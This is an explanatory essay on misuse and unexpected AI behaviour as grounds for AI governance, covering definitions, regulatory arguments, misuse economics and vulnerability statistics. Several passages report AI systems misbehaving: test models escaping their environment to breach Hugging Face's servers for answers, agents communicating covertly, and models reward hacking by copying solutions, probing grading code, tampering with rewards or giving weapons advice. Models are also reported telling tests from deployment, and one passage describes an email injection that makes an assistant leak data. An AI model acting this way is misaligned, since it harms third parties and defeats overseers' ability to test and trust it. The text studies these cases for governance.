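# AI misuse and unexpected harmful behaviour as reasons for AI governance

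## The argument and its terms

People who call for rules on artificial intelligence (AI) usually give two reasons: someone may use an AI system to do harm, or a system may do harm that nobody intended. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), hackers whose methods point to Russian state espionage used the company's AI model Claude to run phishing campaigns against Ukrainian and European government bodies, and to rebuild their malware whenever security software caught it. In July, OpenAI (2026), another AI company, disclosed that models it was testing for hacking skill broke out of their test environment and into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, to get the test answers.

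### Terms

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, company policies and institutions that shape how people build, release and use AI. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, describes it similarly and adds a normative sense, the aspiration that these arrangements lead to good decisions. Governments create only some of these arrangements. Others include a company's rule against giving untested models internet access and a technical standard that no parliament has voted on.

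Misuse is the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, give nearly the same definition and exclude accidents and incompetent use because they lack intent. They concede that the term is political, because people disagree about which outcomes are harmful. For example, an official who uses facial recognition on dissidents may call it policing. They therefore focus on cases that large parts of society would regard as harmful.

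Unexpected harmful behaviour is harmful conduct by an AI system that neither its developer nor its user intended or foresaw. Foresight can be partial, as the title of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests. A developer may know that a kind of behaviour is possible without expecting the form it takes.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) likewise defines the frontier by comparison with the most advanced existing models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a frontier model as a highly capable model that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. This wording makes it true by definition that frontier models might do serious harm,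 whereas under a definition based on capability, that claim has to be tested against evidence.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using software, the web or other tools. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) adds to this definition that people intervene relatively little while the agent works. The developer is the organisation that builds a model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in a product or in its own work. A hospital that runs a booking assistant on a rented model is a deployer, and a company that sells a chatbot built on its own model is both. The developer usually knows how it trained the model but not what every customer does with it, while the deployer usually knows the setting but seldom knows much about the model.

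### The five premises

The case for governance, set out in full, has five premises:

1. AI systems can do serious harm, through misuse or through unexpected behaviour.
2. Such harm is already happening, or is likely enough to matter.
3. The incentives of developers and deployers, together with existing law, leave too much of the risk in place.
4. Rules can reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.
5. Delay costs more than early action.

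The conclusion is that AI needs governance soon. Company policies and general laws already exist, so this must mean more or better governance than there is now. A critic can resist the conclusion by rejecting just one premise, and the premises require quite different kinds of evidence.

Premise 1 is about what can happen, so one well-documented case is strong evidence for it. Premise 2 is about frequency and likelihood, for which a single case is little evidence. Anthropic cautions that its report covers the most notable and novel operations it found, not typical misuse. The World Internet Conference sorts frontier risks into five areas and judges that three of them (crime and other misuse, the integrity of information, and critical systems) have already produced real harm to a considerable extent. It concludes that the conditions that might trigger catastrophic risks remain poorly understood.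 For those risks, premise 2 depends on the phrase "likely enough to matter", which combines probability with severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an event that kills a million people has the same expected death toll as the certain loss of a thousand lives a year. People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree widely about the probability of such an event.

Premise 3 depends on an externality, which is a cost that falls on people other than those whose decision causes it. A developer that bore the whole cost of the harm its models did would have a selfish reason to take care, but when strangers bear much of that cost, it will tend to take too little care. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, doubts that even willing companies could contain severe risks alone. The law can move the cost back to whoever caused it, but it does so unevenly. Hacking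 and fraud are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses, and Anderljung and colleagues note that liability is much easier to impose on a developer who sets out to build a dangerous system. When a model behaves unexpectedly, there is no such intent to punish. After the Hugging Face breach, Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malice on OpenAI's part, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* anticipated questions about liability and disclosure. Premise 3 may therefore hold for unexpected behaviour and fail for some kinds of misuse, or the reverse, so the argument has to be made separately for each.

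Many people who share the worry disagree about premise 4. Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", in which a restriction may block more good uses than bad ones. When they wrote, for example, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 would not draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. They defend limits on what AI models can do, or on who may use them, only where other measures fall short, the potential harm is high and a targeted limit is available. Kembery also warns that over-regulation could entrench the values of a few powerful actors at the expense of everyone else's.

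Premise 5 is the claim that waiting for conclusive evidence about AI risks is a worse mistake than acting too early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. Governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. The report does not claim that waiting is worse, and it recommends no particular policy.

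### Reasons and triggers

An incident (an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm) can "motivate" AI governance in two senses. It may justify a rule by supporting one of the premises of the argument for it. Or it may cause legislators to pass a rule, whether or not the rule is a good one.

The harms that justify rules are not always the ones that lead to laws. A fraud that costs each of a million victims a small sum may justify a rule, yet never be debated in a legislature. A single frightening story may persuade legislators to pass a law that would not have prevented the event behind it.

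Calls for action after an event usually mix the two senses. In September 2022 the US congresswoman Anna Eshoo asked for an investigation into misuse of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI had released a month earlier. As Anderljung and Hazell recount, she cited propaganda, violent imagery and pornography among the harms and wanted the model "governed appropriately". These harms were her reasons for writing, while the model's release was the occasion. The July 2026 breach drew a similar response from Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. He called for mandatory independent safety testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents, according to Henrys's *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same breach. In a post quoted in Gold's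 *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s servers* (2026), he argued that defenders everywhere need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones.

### Misuse, accident and structure

By 2019, AI risks were usually divided into misuse and accidents, according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly those with malicious motives. Accidents were cases where systems behaved in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car misreading its surroundings and crashing.

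Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that both categories described only the last cause in the chain leading to harm. They added a third, structural risk, in which a technology does harm by changing the circumstances in which people make decisions, or those circumstances push people to use the technology dangerously. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent but contested reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which helped widen the war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Their AI example is nuclear deterrence. If AI made it easier to find a rival's hidden missiles and submarines, even a defensive state might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis.

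The division matters because each category suggests a different remedy. One tries to prevent misuse by changing a malicious person's motives or cutting off their access, and accidents by making engineers more careful or competent. Neither approach helps much if anyone else in the same situation would have taken the same risk. The remedy then has to change the situation, through liability, regulation or agreement among competitors.

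The categories can overlap, as they did when an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a person in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a plain accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The case illustrates premise 3 because the company had the safety device and its incentives led staff to disable it.

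The Uber case also falls between misuse and accident, because nobody wanted the death but someone made a choice that made it more likely. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one person placed negligent harm between the two categories. Another, Rohin Shah, replied that calling something an accident need not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structural risk as overlapping with both misuse and accident. Since all three can apply to the same event, it is better to ask how each applies than to assign the event to one category.

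Bengio and colleagues keep a modified form of this division, grouping risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks include effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, which an argument based only on misuse and unexpected behaviour does not cover. These effects may also justify rules, but that would need a separate argument.

### The three problems of "Frontier AI Regulation"

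In July 2023, Anderljung and 23 co-authors from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published the fullest early case for regulating the most capable models. Many AI rules then in force or under discussion applied to particular settings, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure. The group thought these rules were useful but likely to miss some of the most serious risks from general-purpose models, because of three problems.

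They called one the unexpected capabilities problem. As developers add data, computing power and parameters (the model's adjustable numbers, also called weights), the model's average error on its training task falls smoothly, but particular skills can improve abruptly. Their examples include modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Schuett notes that some researchers deny that sudden jumps are a basic property of larger models, and others find the idea poorly defined. The problem remains whoever is right, because capabilities also change after release. Users discovered that telling a model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems. Customers train models further on their own data, or connect them to search engines and other tools. And the range of tasks a general-purpose model might perform is too large for anyone to test in full.

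The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably make a released model behave as they want. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get past the refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in material that a model reads. For example, an email that looks harmless to its recipient may contain text that causes an AI assistant to send the recipient's private data to a stranger. Even a perfectly obedient model could be misused, because the same writing skill can be used for a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign, and developers cannot tell during training how it will be used.

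The proliferation problem is that a capability controlled by one developer soon spreads to people whom nobody controls. In 2023 a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to train but vastly less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Models spread through open release, imitation and theft. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms. A group at Stanford then spent less than $600 on an attempt to recreate ChatGPT from LLaMA. Matching AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, took researchers longer, about two years. Accusations of imitation continue. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese laboratories accused of copying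 Anthropic's models. Falling costs give still more people access. Kembery cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every 8.4 months, and warns that rules which apply only above a threshold of training computation will miss small models with dangerous abilities.

The three problems make one another worse. Suppose a model can help a novice make a pathogen, but its developer does not know this and so builds no safeguard against it. If the developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them, anyone who later discovers the ability can exploit it, and the developer cannot fix or recall the copies. The developer learns how important it was to keep the weights secret only after they are out. Rules for hospitals or power stations would not prevent this, because the person who misuses the model may be a criminal outside every regulated sector.

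Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation should cover a model's whole life, from development through release to later modification. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and enforcement that might include licensing. They expected self-regulation to be insufficient, and they warned against both overregulation and moving too slowly. The three problems they identified support some of the five premises more than others. Unknown abilities and weak control support premise 1, and much of the support for premise 5 comes from the impossibility of recalling a released model. The problems support premise 4 less, and proliferation even weakens it, because rules can hardly affect a capability that criminals and hostile governments already have.

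The 2019 and 2023 texts are historical statements of the case, and much of their content was forecast. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that existing models did not yet appear to pose severe risks to public safety, as they defined them, but asked regulators to assume that the next generation might. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies had released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Anderljung and colleagues had also worried about models that behave differently in tests and in use. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish the two settings, which makes testing before release less reliable. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though most such measures remained voluntary.

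## Misuse: harm that someone intends

The definition of misuse that Anderljung and Hazell give requires both intent and harm, and each is harder to establish than it looks.

### Hard cases

A clinic worker who knows that chatbots make mistakes might still copy a table of drug doses from one into a patient leaflet without checking it, and patients might fall ill as a result. Like the Uber crash, this case fits neither of the two usual reasons for AI governance, because the worker did not want to hurt anyone but foresaw that the table might be wrong. Negligence law and professional rules have to deal with most reckless use.

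Misuse is also hard to identify when a state acts within its own laws. According to 24 Kanal's *Отчет Anthropic о злоупотреблениях со стороны Claude раскрывает подробности масштабных кибератак* (2026), a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The definition makes no exception for lawful acts. An intelligence service watches people on purpose, so whether its surveillance is misuse depends on whether it is harmful, and the service and its targets will disagree about that. Anderljung and Hazell's appeal to broad agreement settles some cases, such as the use of facial and voice recognition against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, where a UN report found possible crimes against humanity, but it doesn't settle whether an ordinary wiretap is misuse. In the Malian case, Anthropic, a private American company, decided that the platform was misuse.

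Researchers who probe a model may do the same things a criminal would do. In 2021 two researchers reversed the scoring in MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, so that it favoured toxic molecules. Within hours, the program had listed more than 40,000 on an ordinary laptop, some with a higher predicted toxicity than the nerve agent VX. The researchers wanted to find out what would happen, so by the definition this was not misuse. But a developer who reads usage logs can't see why someone made a request. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. One of them had reached the model from a region where Anthropic does not offer it, and spent weeks planning experiments on avian influenza. Anthropic banned the accounts, although the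 description leaves the scientists' aims open. Asking people about their aims would not help much, since Bengio and colleagues report that some testers got past safety filters by claiming to do legitimate research.

The definition also does not specify who must be harmed, so strictly read, it covers a person who asks a chatbot for help in injuring themselves. The externality argument for rules hardly applies there, because most of the harm falls on the person who makes the decision. A safeguard needs another justification, such as a duty to protect people in crisis or ordinary product safety. Slowly becoming dependent on a companion app is not misuse, because the user intends no harm.

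### How AI adds to harm

AI can let unskilled people do what used to take skill. Many tools for making fake images are free or cheap and need no technical knowledge, and criminals sell ready-made AI hacking tools on underground markets.

AI also cuts the cost of each attempt. In 2023 OpenAI charged $0.002 for about 750 words, by Anderljung and Hazell's figures, so a million emails of 150 words each would have cost $400. Suppose that a fraudster spends $5 worth of time on each personal letter, and that one letter in a thousand brings in $1,000. The average letter brings in $1, for a net loss of $4. If each letter costs a small fraction of a cent, the same fraud makes nearly $1 a letter, even though the letters are no more convincing. Researchers found roughly this pattern in a small test of a program they built in 2018 to write phishing messages on Twitter, tailored to each target. It worked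 much faster than a person and got a similar share of people to click.

Operations can be larger when each attempt takes little effort. 24 Kanal describes a French company that ran 70 fake news sites and 250 accounts on X, with 8,913 articles in 20 languages. It also describes a hacking group that scanned 1.8 million Android apps for secret keys left in the code. In Bangladesh, a single operator's program produced 1,500 invented headlines. These numbers measure output, not how many people read or believed the articles.

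Finally, AI can make experts more capable. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Reuters that a year earlier the models would have been worse at improving drone or missile software. Anthropic has since found operators in China, Russia and Yemen using Claude for weapons software or for related intelligence and procurement work.

Researchers disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or experts, and the answer affects which rules could work. Helping novices increases the number of people who could do harm, but a novice may give up when a chatbot refuses. An expert is more likely to download an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can copy, and run it where the developer can't monitor its use.

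### The misuse-use trade-off

Most of these abilities are dual-use, meaning that people can use them for good or bad ends. A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang may both ask how someone could break into the hospital's network.

Anderljung and Hazell express the misuse-use trade-off as the product of two ratios. The Value Ratio compares the total harm of the misuses with the total benefit of the uses:

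(number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

The Targetedness Ratio compares what a restriction does to each:

(share of misuses it catches ÷ share of good uses it catches by mistake) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the benefit it destroys, leaving aside the cost of running it. Suppose a filter catches 90% of misuses and 5% of good uses, and completely blocks whatever it catches, giving it a Targetedness Ratio of 18. If one request in 10,000 is a misuse, the filter is worthwhile only when the average misuse does more than about 550 times as much harm as the average use does good. This is probably true for questions about nerve agents but not for marketing emails.

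Nobody has reliable numbers to put into the formula, and Anderljung and Hazell list such estimates as future work. Averages are also a poor guide when one very rare misuse could outweigh all the others. Blocking a user also prevents less misuse if that user can turn to another tool.

Restricting a model is only one way to intervene against misuse. Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse Chain" in which someone acquires the necessary abilities, carries out the misuse and causes harm, and then others respond. People who intervene later usually know more. A mail filter can examine the message and its sender, and the police can interview the victim, while a developer sees only a request for a polite email. That is partly why societies mostly handle intentional harm by limiting the damage and punishing the offender. Chemical weapons are an exception, since a treaty restricts their ingredients.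 Limiting the damage can have large benefits. One study that Anderljung and Hazell cite estimated that people would see 300 times as much spam without anti-spam technology.

### Toxins, images and phishing

Of the three cases Anderljung and Hazell consider, the argument for restricting the model is strongest for toxins. The harm could be enormous, nobody can shield every possible target, and punishment after an attack comes too late. Few people have a good reason to see highly toxic designs, so it is practical to make those who do, such as researchers developing countermeasures, apply for approval. A developer could therefore keep the model on its own servers, filter out the most toxic results and log each user's requests. But the MegaSyn researchers used public data and software, so a determined person could build a substitute. That person would still have to make the substance, and Anderljung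 and Hazell think screening by companies that synthesise chemicals probably matters more than limits on the model.

Few developers of biological AI tools have taken similar precautions. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the best-performing tools had a high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

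Images are harder to filter. People can describe a violent scene in innocent words, and a filter that blocks suspicious words may also block a request for a picture of a swimmer doing the breaststroke. Anderljung and Hazell expected such filters to produce more false alarms than correct detections. They preferred measures that help at later stages, such as invisible watermarks that could let social media platforms recognise AI-generated images and label or remove them.

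Later evidence on labels and watermarks is not encouraging. In one study cited by Bengio and colleagues, warning labels raised people's accuracy at spotting AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%. Skilled users can also remove watermarks. Another study estimated that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic. A label does little for the woman in such a video, who suffers even if every viewer knows that it is fake. Restrictions on the tools therefore look better for sexual images than Anderljung and Hazell's general discussion of images suggests. They thought that an app made only to undress people in photographs does more harm than good, so society loses almost nothing by blocking it. For general image models, Bengio and colleagues report that removing sexual content from the training data is emerging as an effective barrier.

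The case for restricting what a model will write is weakest for spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a message tailored to one victim. The text may look just like a normal business email, so a model that refused to write it would also refuse many legitimate requests. Criminals could also retrain a model to comply. Anderljung and Hazell place more emphasis on mail systems that examine incoming messages, whether a person or a model wrote them. They still want developers to log suspicious requests and investigate users who make many of them. Developers have a reason to keep some details of this monitoring secret, because it works better when few people know them.

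### What developers and researchers have found

Developers can see misuse that no one else can, because it happens on their own systems. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, and another in September 2026 that covers hacking, surveillance, influence operations, conventional weapons, biological misuse, fraud and the unauthorised copying of its models' abilities. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that Russia-linked hackers targeted more than 20 organisations. In another operation, criminals stole more than 2,100 login tokens from 40 corporate systems in 34 hours.

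AI systems are doing more of the work in such attacks. In November 2025, a developer reported that attackers had automated 80–90% of the effort in one intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out alone from start to finish. That changed in July, when OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. By October, according to ITWeb, OpenAI had paused some work on its newest Astra model because tests indicated that it could reach a critical level of hacking ability. With suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

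Threat reports give little idea of how common misuse is. Martin notes that Anthropic gave no overall figures. Twice as many cases in next year's report could mean twice as many attackers or a larger team looking for them. Apart from one case of copying, none of the reported misuse involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. The tighter safeguards on those models may have worked, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. Either way, the damage it did find came from less capable models, which rules written only for frontier models might not cover.

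Surveys and crime statistics give some idea of the scale of some harms. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without consent. They judge that AI very likely contributed to the recent growth of phishing, because it can easily do the task and several sources describe criminals using it. They think its contribution to the theft of data and passwords was limited and probably secondary to other causes. Fraud statistics are especially weak because embarrassed victims often do not report the crime.

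Controlled studies come closer to measuring what AI adds. In an "uplift study", researchers give one group an AI model and another group only the internet, set both the same task and compare the results. For biological weapons they must use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, because the real task could break national law or an international treaty. Early studies found little or no effect, and most differences were not statistically significant. However, their participants were few and possibly unrepresentative, and the models they used quickly became outdated. In 2025 Anthropic published a trial in which a model without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help on tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues call the overall evidence mixed.

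Tests of the models alone give more dramatic results. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. But a person who gets good answers must still find equipment, obtain controlled materials and carry out difficult steps by hand, and some experts think these obstacles would stop most novices.

AI's effects on victims are easier to study. In one experiment, people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. In another, talking to an AI system shifted people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 points for talking to another person. Both results come from laboratory conditions, and there is still little evidence about manipulation in everyday life.

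### Marginal risk

Critics of AI rules often reply that misuse is real but that AI adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what people could already create without it. They argue that a chatbot protects nobody by refusing to give a would-be poisoner information that is available in a library. They add that defenders use AI too, so the public may be no worse off even if attackers gain from it.

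The objection is useful because it requires a comparison instead of a frightening example, but the answer depends on what counts as already available. Suppose ten companies release models in turn, each a little more helpful to criminals than the last. Every company can truthfully say that its model adds almost nothing to what a rival already offers, yet the ten releases together may add a lot. Comparing a model with its rivals is the right way to judge whether one company's refusal would protect anyone, but judging whether AI as a whole needs rules requires a comparison with a world without these models.

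Software flaws allow an unusually good test because public counts exist for both the flaws people find and the flaws attackers exploit. A newly disclosed flaw usually gets a number in a shared register called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, an American security company, had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. CVE.ICU, a separate tracker, counted 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, and that share has been stable.

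If the share of flaws that are exploited stays constant while the total number of flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. With CVE.ICU's totals, a 1.4% share would mean 674 exploited flaws in 2025 and 1,367 so far in 2026.

The actual rise was smaller, because the share had been higher in 2025. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws in 2025 to its list of those known to have been exploited. The 2026 figure had reached 1,363 by mid-November, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026).

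| Period | Flaws recorded (CVE.ICU) | Flaws newly listed as exploited (VulnCheck) | Exploited as a share of recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48,150 | 884 | 1.8% |
| 2026 to mid-November | 97,664 | 1,363 | 1.4% |

VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) shows a similar decline, from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. So the share has been stable only within 2026. The number of exploited flaws has grown by 54% with six weeks of the year left. At that pace, it would grow by about three-quarters over the full year.

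Most of that growth is recent. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws between January and June, only 10% more than in the previous six months, while new CVE entries rose by 45%. Garrity concluded that people had overhyped AI's effect, but warned that attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure. If VulnCheck's counting method stayed the same, it added almost 870 more flaws between July and mid-November, more than twice the monthly rate of the first half.

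Other catalogues differ on the size of the rise, and even on whether there was one. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) found no increase in the US government's list as of July. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. That is only about one in 431 of all new flaws, by the figures in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). Zero Day Clock, a public tracker that merges several lists, including VulnCheck's, had 674 for the same eight months. Either the number rose very steeply in the autumn or these lists differ in how they count, so the exact size of the rise is less certain than its direction.

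The 1.4% figure also does not measure the chance that attackers will exploit a given new flaw. Fewer than half of the flaws VulnCheck added to its exploited list in 2025 had CVE numbers from that year, so the ratio divides a mix of old and new flaws by new ones alone. The denominator also grows for clerical reasons. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which is one reason Zero Day Clock does not divide one count by the other. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) adds that some organisations have been filling in old records.

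None of these counts measures the amount of harm. A flaw appears once on a list whether attackers used it against one abandoned website or a thousand hospitals. French investigators found that saboteurs had compromised equipment at about 700 supermarkets, including a type of refrigeration controller. An attack on that scale might add one entry to a list, or none if the flaw was already listed. The lists also do not record whether attackers used AI. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI help, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. That suggests AI-found flaws are not especially dangerous, but it does not show how often attackers use AI to exploit other flaws.

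Defenders have benefited from AI. Google's staff and tools found 401 of the 433 flaws fixed in one July update of the Chrome browser, and Mozilla used AI to find and fix 271 flaws for a single release of Firefox. Garrity thinks wider access to strong models is more likely to favour defenders than attackers, since defenders can repair software before anyone attacks it.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, argue that this depends on who gets the model first. They treat the release of a new model as a race between defenders and attackers. The defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, test it, send it out and wait for people to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, or study the published repair to work out what it fixed, and build a working attack. Each side's chance of completing most of these steps in a given round depends on the AI model it has.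 When both sides receive a better model at once, both speed up, but the attacker's path is shorter, so defenders do not benefit and may lose. Defenders gain if they get the model early, as Mozilla did with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The success rates are estimates from a panel of language models, not measurements of real attacks, so the analysis shows how giving both sides the same model could fail to help defenders, but not how often it does.

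The available evidence on the speed of attacks fits their concern. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Repairs still depend on human labour. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended the project's rewards for reported flaws in January because AI-written reports had overwhelmed the team.

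The best reply to the marginal-risk objection is therefore that more flaws become public and attackers exploit them sooner, which leaves anyone who installs fixes late exposed to all of them. This holds even if AI-found flaws are no more dangerous than others and defenders find most of them. The reply is weakest on causation, because the rise in exploited flaws may partly reflect better detection or a few busy criminal groups, and no one has yet tied it to a matching rise in losses.

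Defenders also have the most to gain in software, since a company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day. Vaccines take far longer to develop and distribute. Victims of sexual deepfakes have no comparable fix, so the objection has to rely entirely on the claim that people could have made the image anyway, which was once true only of people with skill and time.

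## Unexpected harmful behaviour: harm that nobody intended

Every case of misuse involves a person who wanted to do harm. People often call harm that nobody intended "unexpected", but they use the word for four different things: a capability that nobody predicted, an ordinary error, a harmful way of achieving an assigned goal, and behaviour that some people foresaw but nobody tested for.

### Four meanings of "unexpected"

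An unpredicted capability is something a model can do that its developer did not know about. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company discovered after the breach that agents in training had occasionally found ways to pass messages to one another without any tool for doing so. It thinks this behaviour carried over from other exercises in which agents had to cooperate. A capability does no harm until a person or a system uses it, so governance can start with finding out what models can do, through tests during development, more tests after release, and reports of surprising results. Developers also need to isolate untested models well, because nobody can write a specific rule against an unknown ability.

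An ordinary error is a plain mistake, such as a wrong word in a transcript or a tumour missed on a scan. The total number of such errors can be predicted from the error rate. If a program gets one word in 200 wrong, a hospital that uses it to write 1,000 letters of 200 words each should expect about 1,000 wrong words, although it cannot know where they will be. Societies have long dealt with products that fail at a known rate, and the usual remedies (accuracy standards, human checks and liability for defects) mostly apply to AI too.

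A system takes a harmful route to an assigned goal when it uses means that nobody would have approved. Better models usually make fewer errors, but they may take harmful routes more often because they can find more of them. Testers have to examine how a system completes its task, not just whether it does, since a system that cheats may complete the task very well. Once the system is in use, safety depends on limiting what it can reach, watching what it does and giving someone the power to stop it.

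"Foreseen but not tested for" describes what people knew, so it can apply to a capability, an error or a harmful route. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), safety researchers and policy analysts had been warning for years before the Hugging Face breach. The natural remedy is a duty to look for known problems and act on any that are found. Foresight also affects liability, because negligence generally depends on what a careful person should have foreseen. A developer that fully expected the harm and went ahead anyway would be reckless, like the clinic worker who copied drug doses without checking them, and the harm would not count as unexpected.

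### How training can reward a harmful route

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is based on a specific result, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, which stands in for what the developer wants. It leaves out limits that most people would take for granted, such as not breaking into another company's systems to find out how to fix a bug.

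In an OpenAI example from about ten years ago, an agent playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. Its designers wanted it to race, but because they rewarded it for points, it learned to hit the same targets again and again instead of finishing the race. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

Training can strengthen such behaviour when cheating earns more reward than honest work. Suppose that honest work solves a hard task in 10% of attempts, while cheating by looking up the answer succeeds in 50%. If every right answer earns one point, honest work earns 0.1 points on average and cheating earns 0.5, so training favours cheating. The developer might take off a point each time it catches the model cheating. Honest work then scores higher on average only if the developer catches more than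 40% of the attempts to cheat. If the task is impossible to solve honestly, the developer must catch more than 50%.

Capable systems also find ways to complete a task that their designers never considered. Most reward hacks are simple, such as finding the answer on a public website. But OpenAI found that one agent, asked to recreate a software package, had obtained the original, copied it into its submission and received a high score. In a training run that contributed to the main model behind the Hugging Face breach, attempts to find hidden files or grading code, and to probe the limits of the available tools, became more common as training went on.

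Rewards for good behaviour can fail in the same way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a reward meant to encourage honesty, which a model exploited by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. In February the company discarded three days of training after noticing this and other signs of reward hacking. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments (the tasks, tools and scoring programs a model practises with) for about a month, and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use too long.

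Anthropic also tested how far cheating spreads by training a model on 80 real environments that were open to reward hacking. It then put the model in simulated situations, some of which drew on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated outside companies. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly.

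This is good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating on tasks can lead it to do other harmful things for a high score. It is weaker evidence about any particular breach, because another language model generated the results of every action in the simulations, and because Anthropic does not think flawed training environments are the only cause of such behaviour.

### The cases of 2026

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

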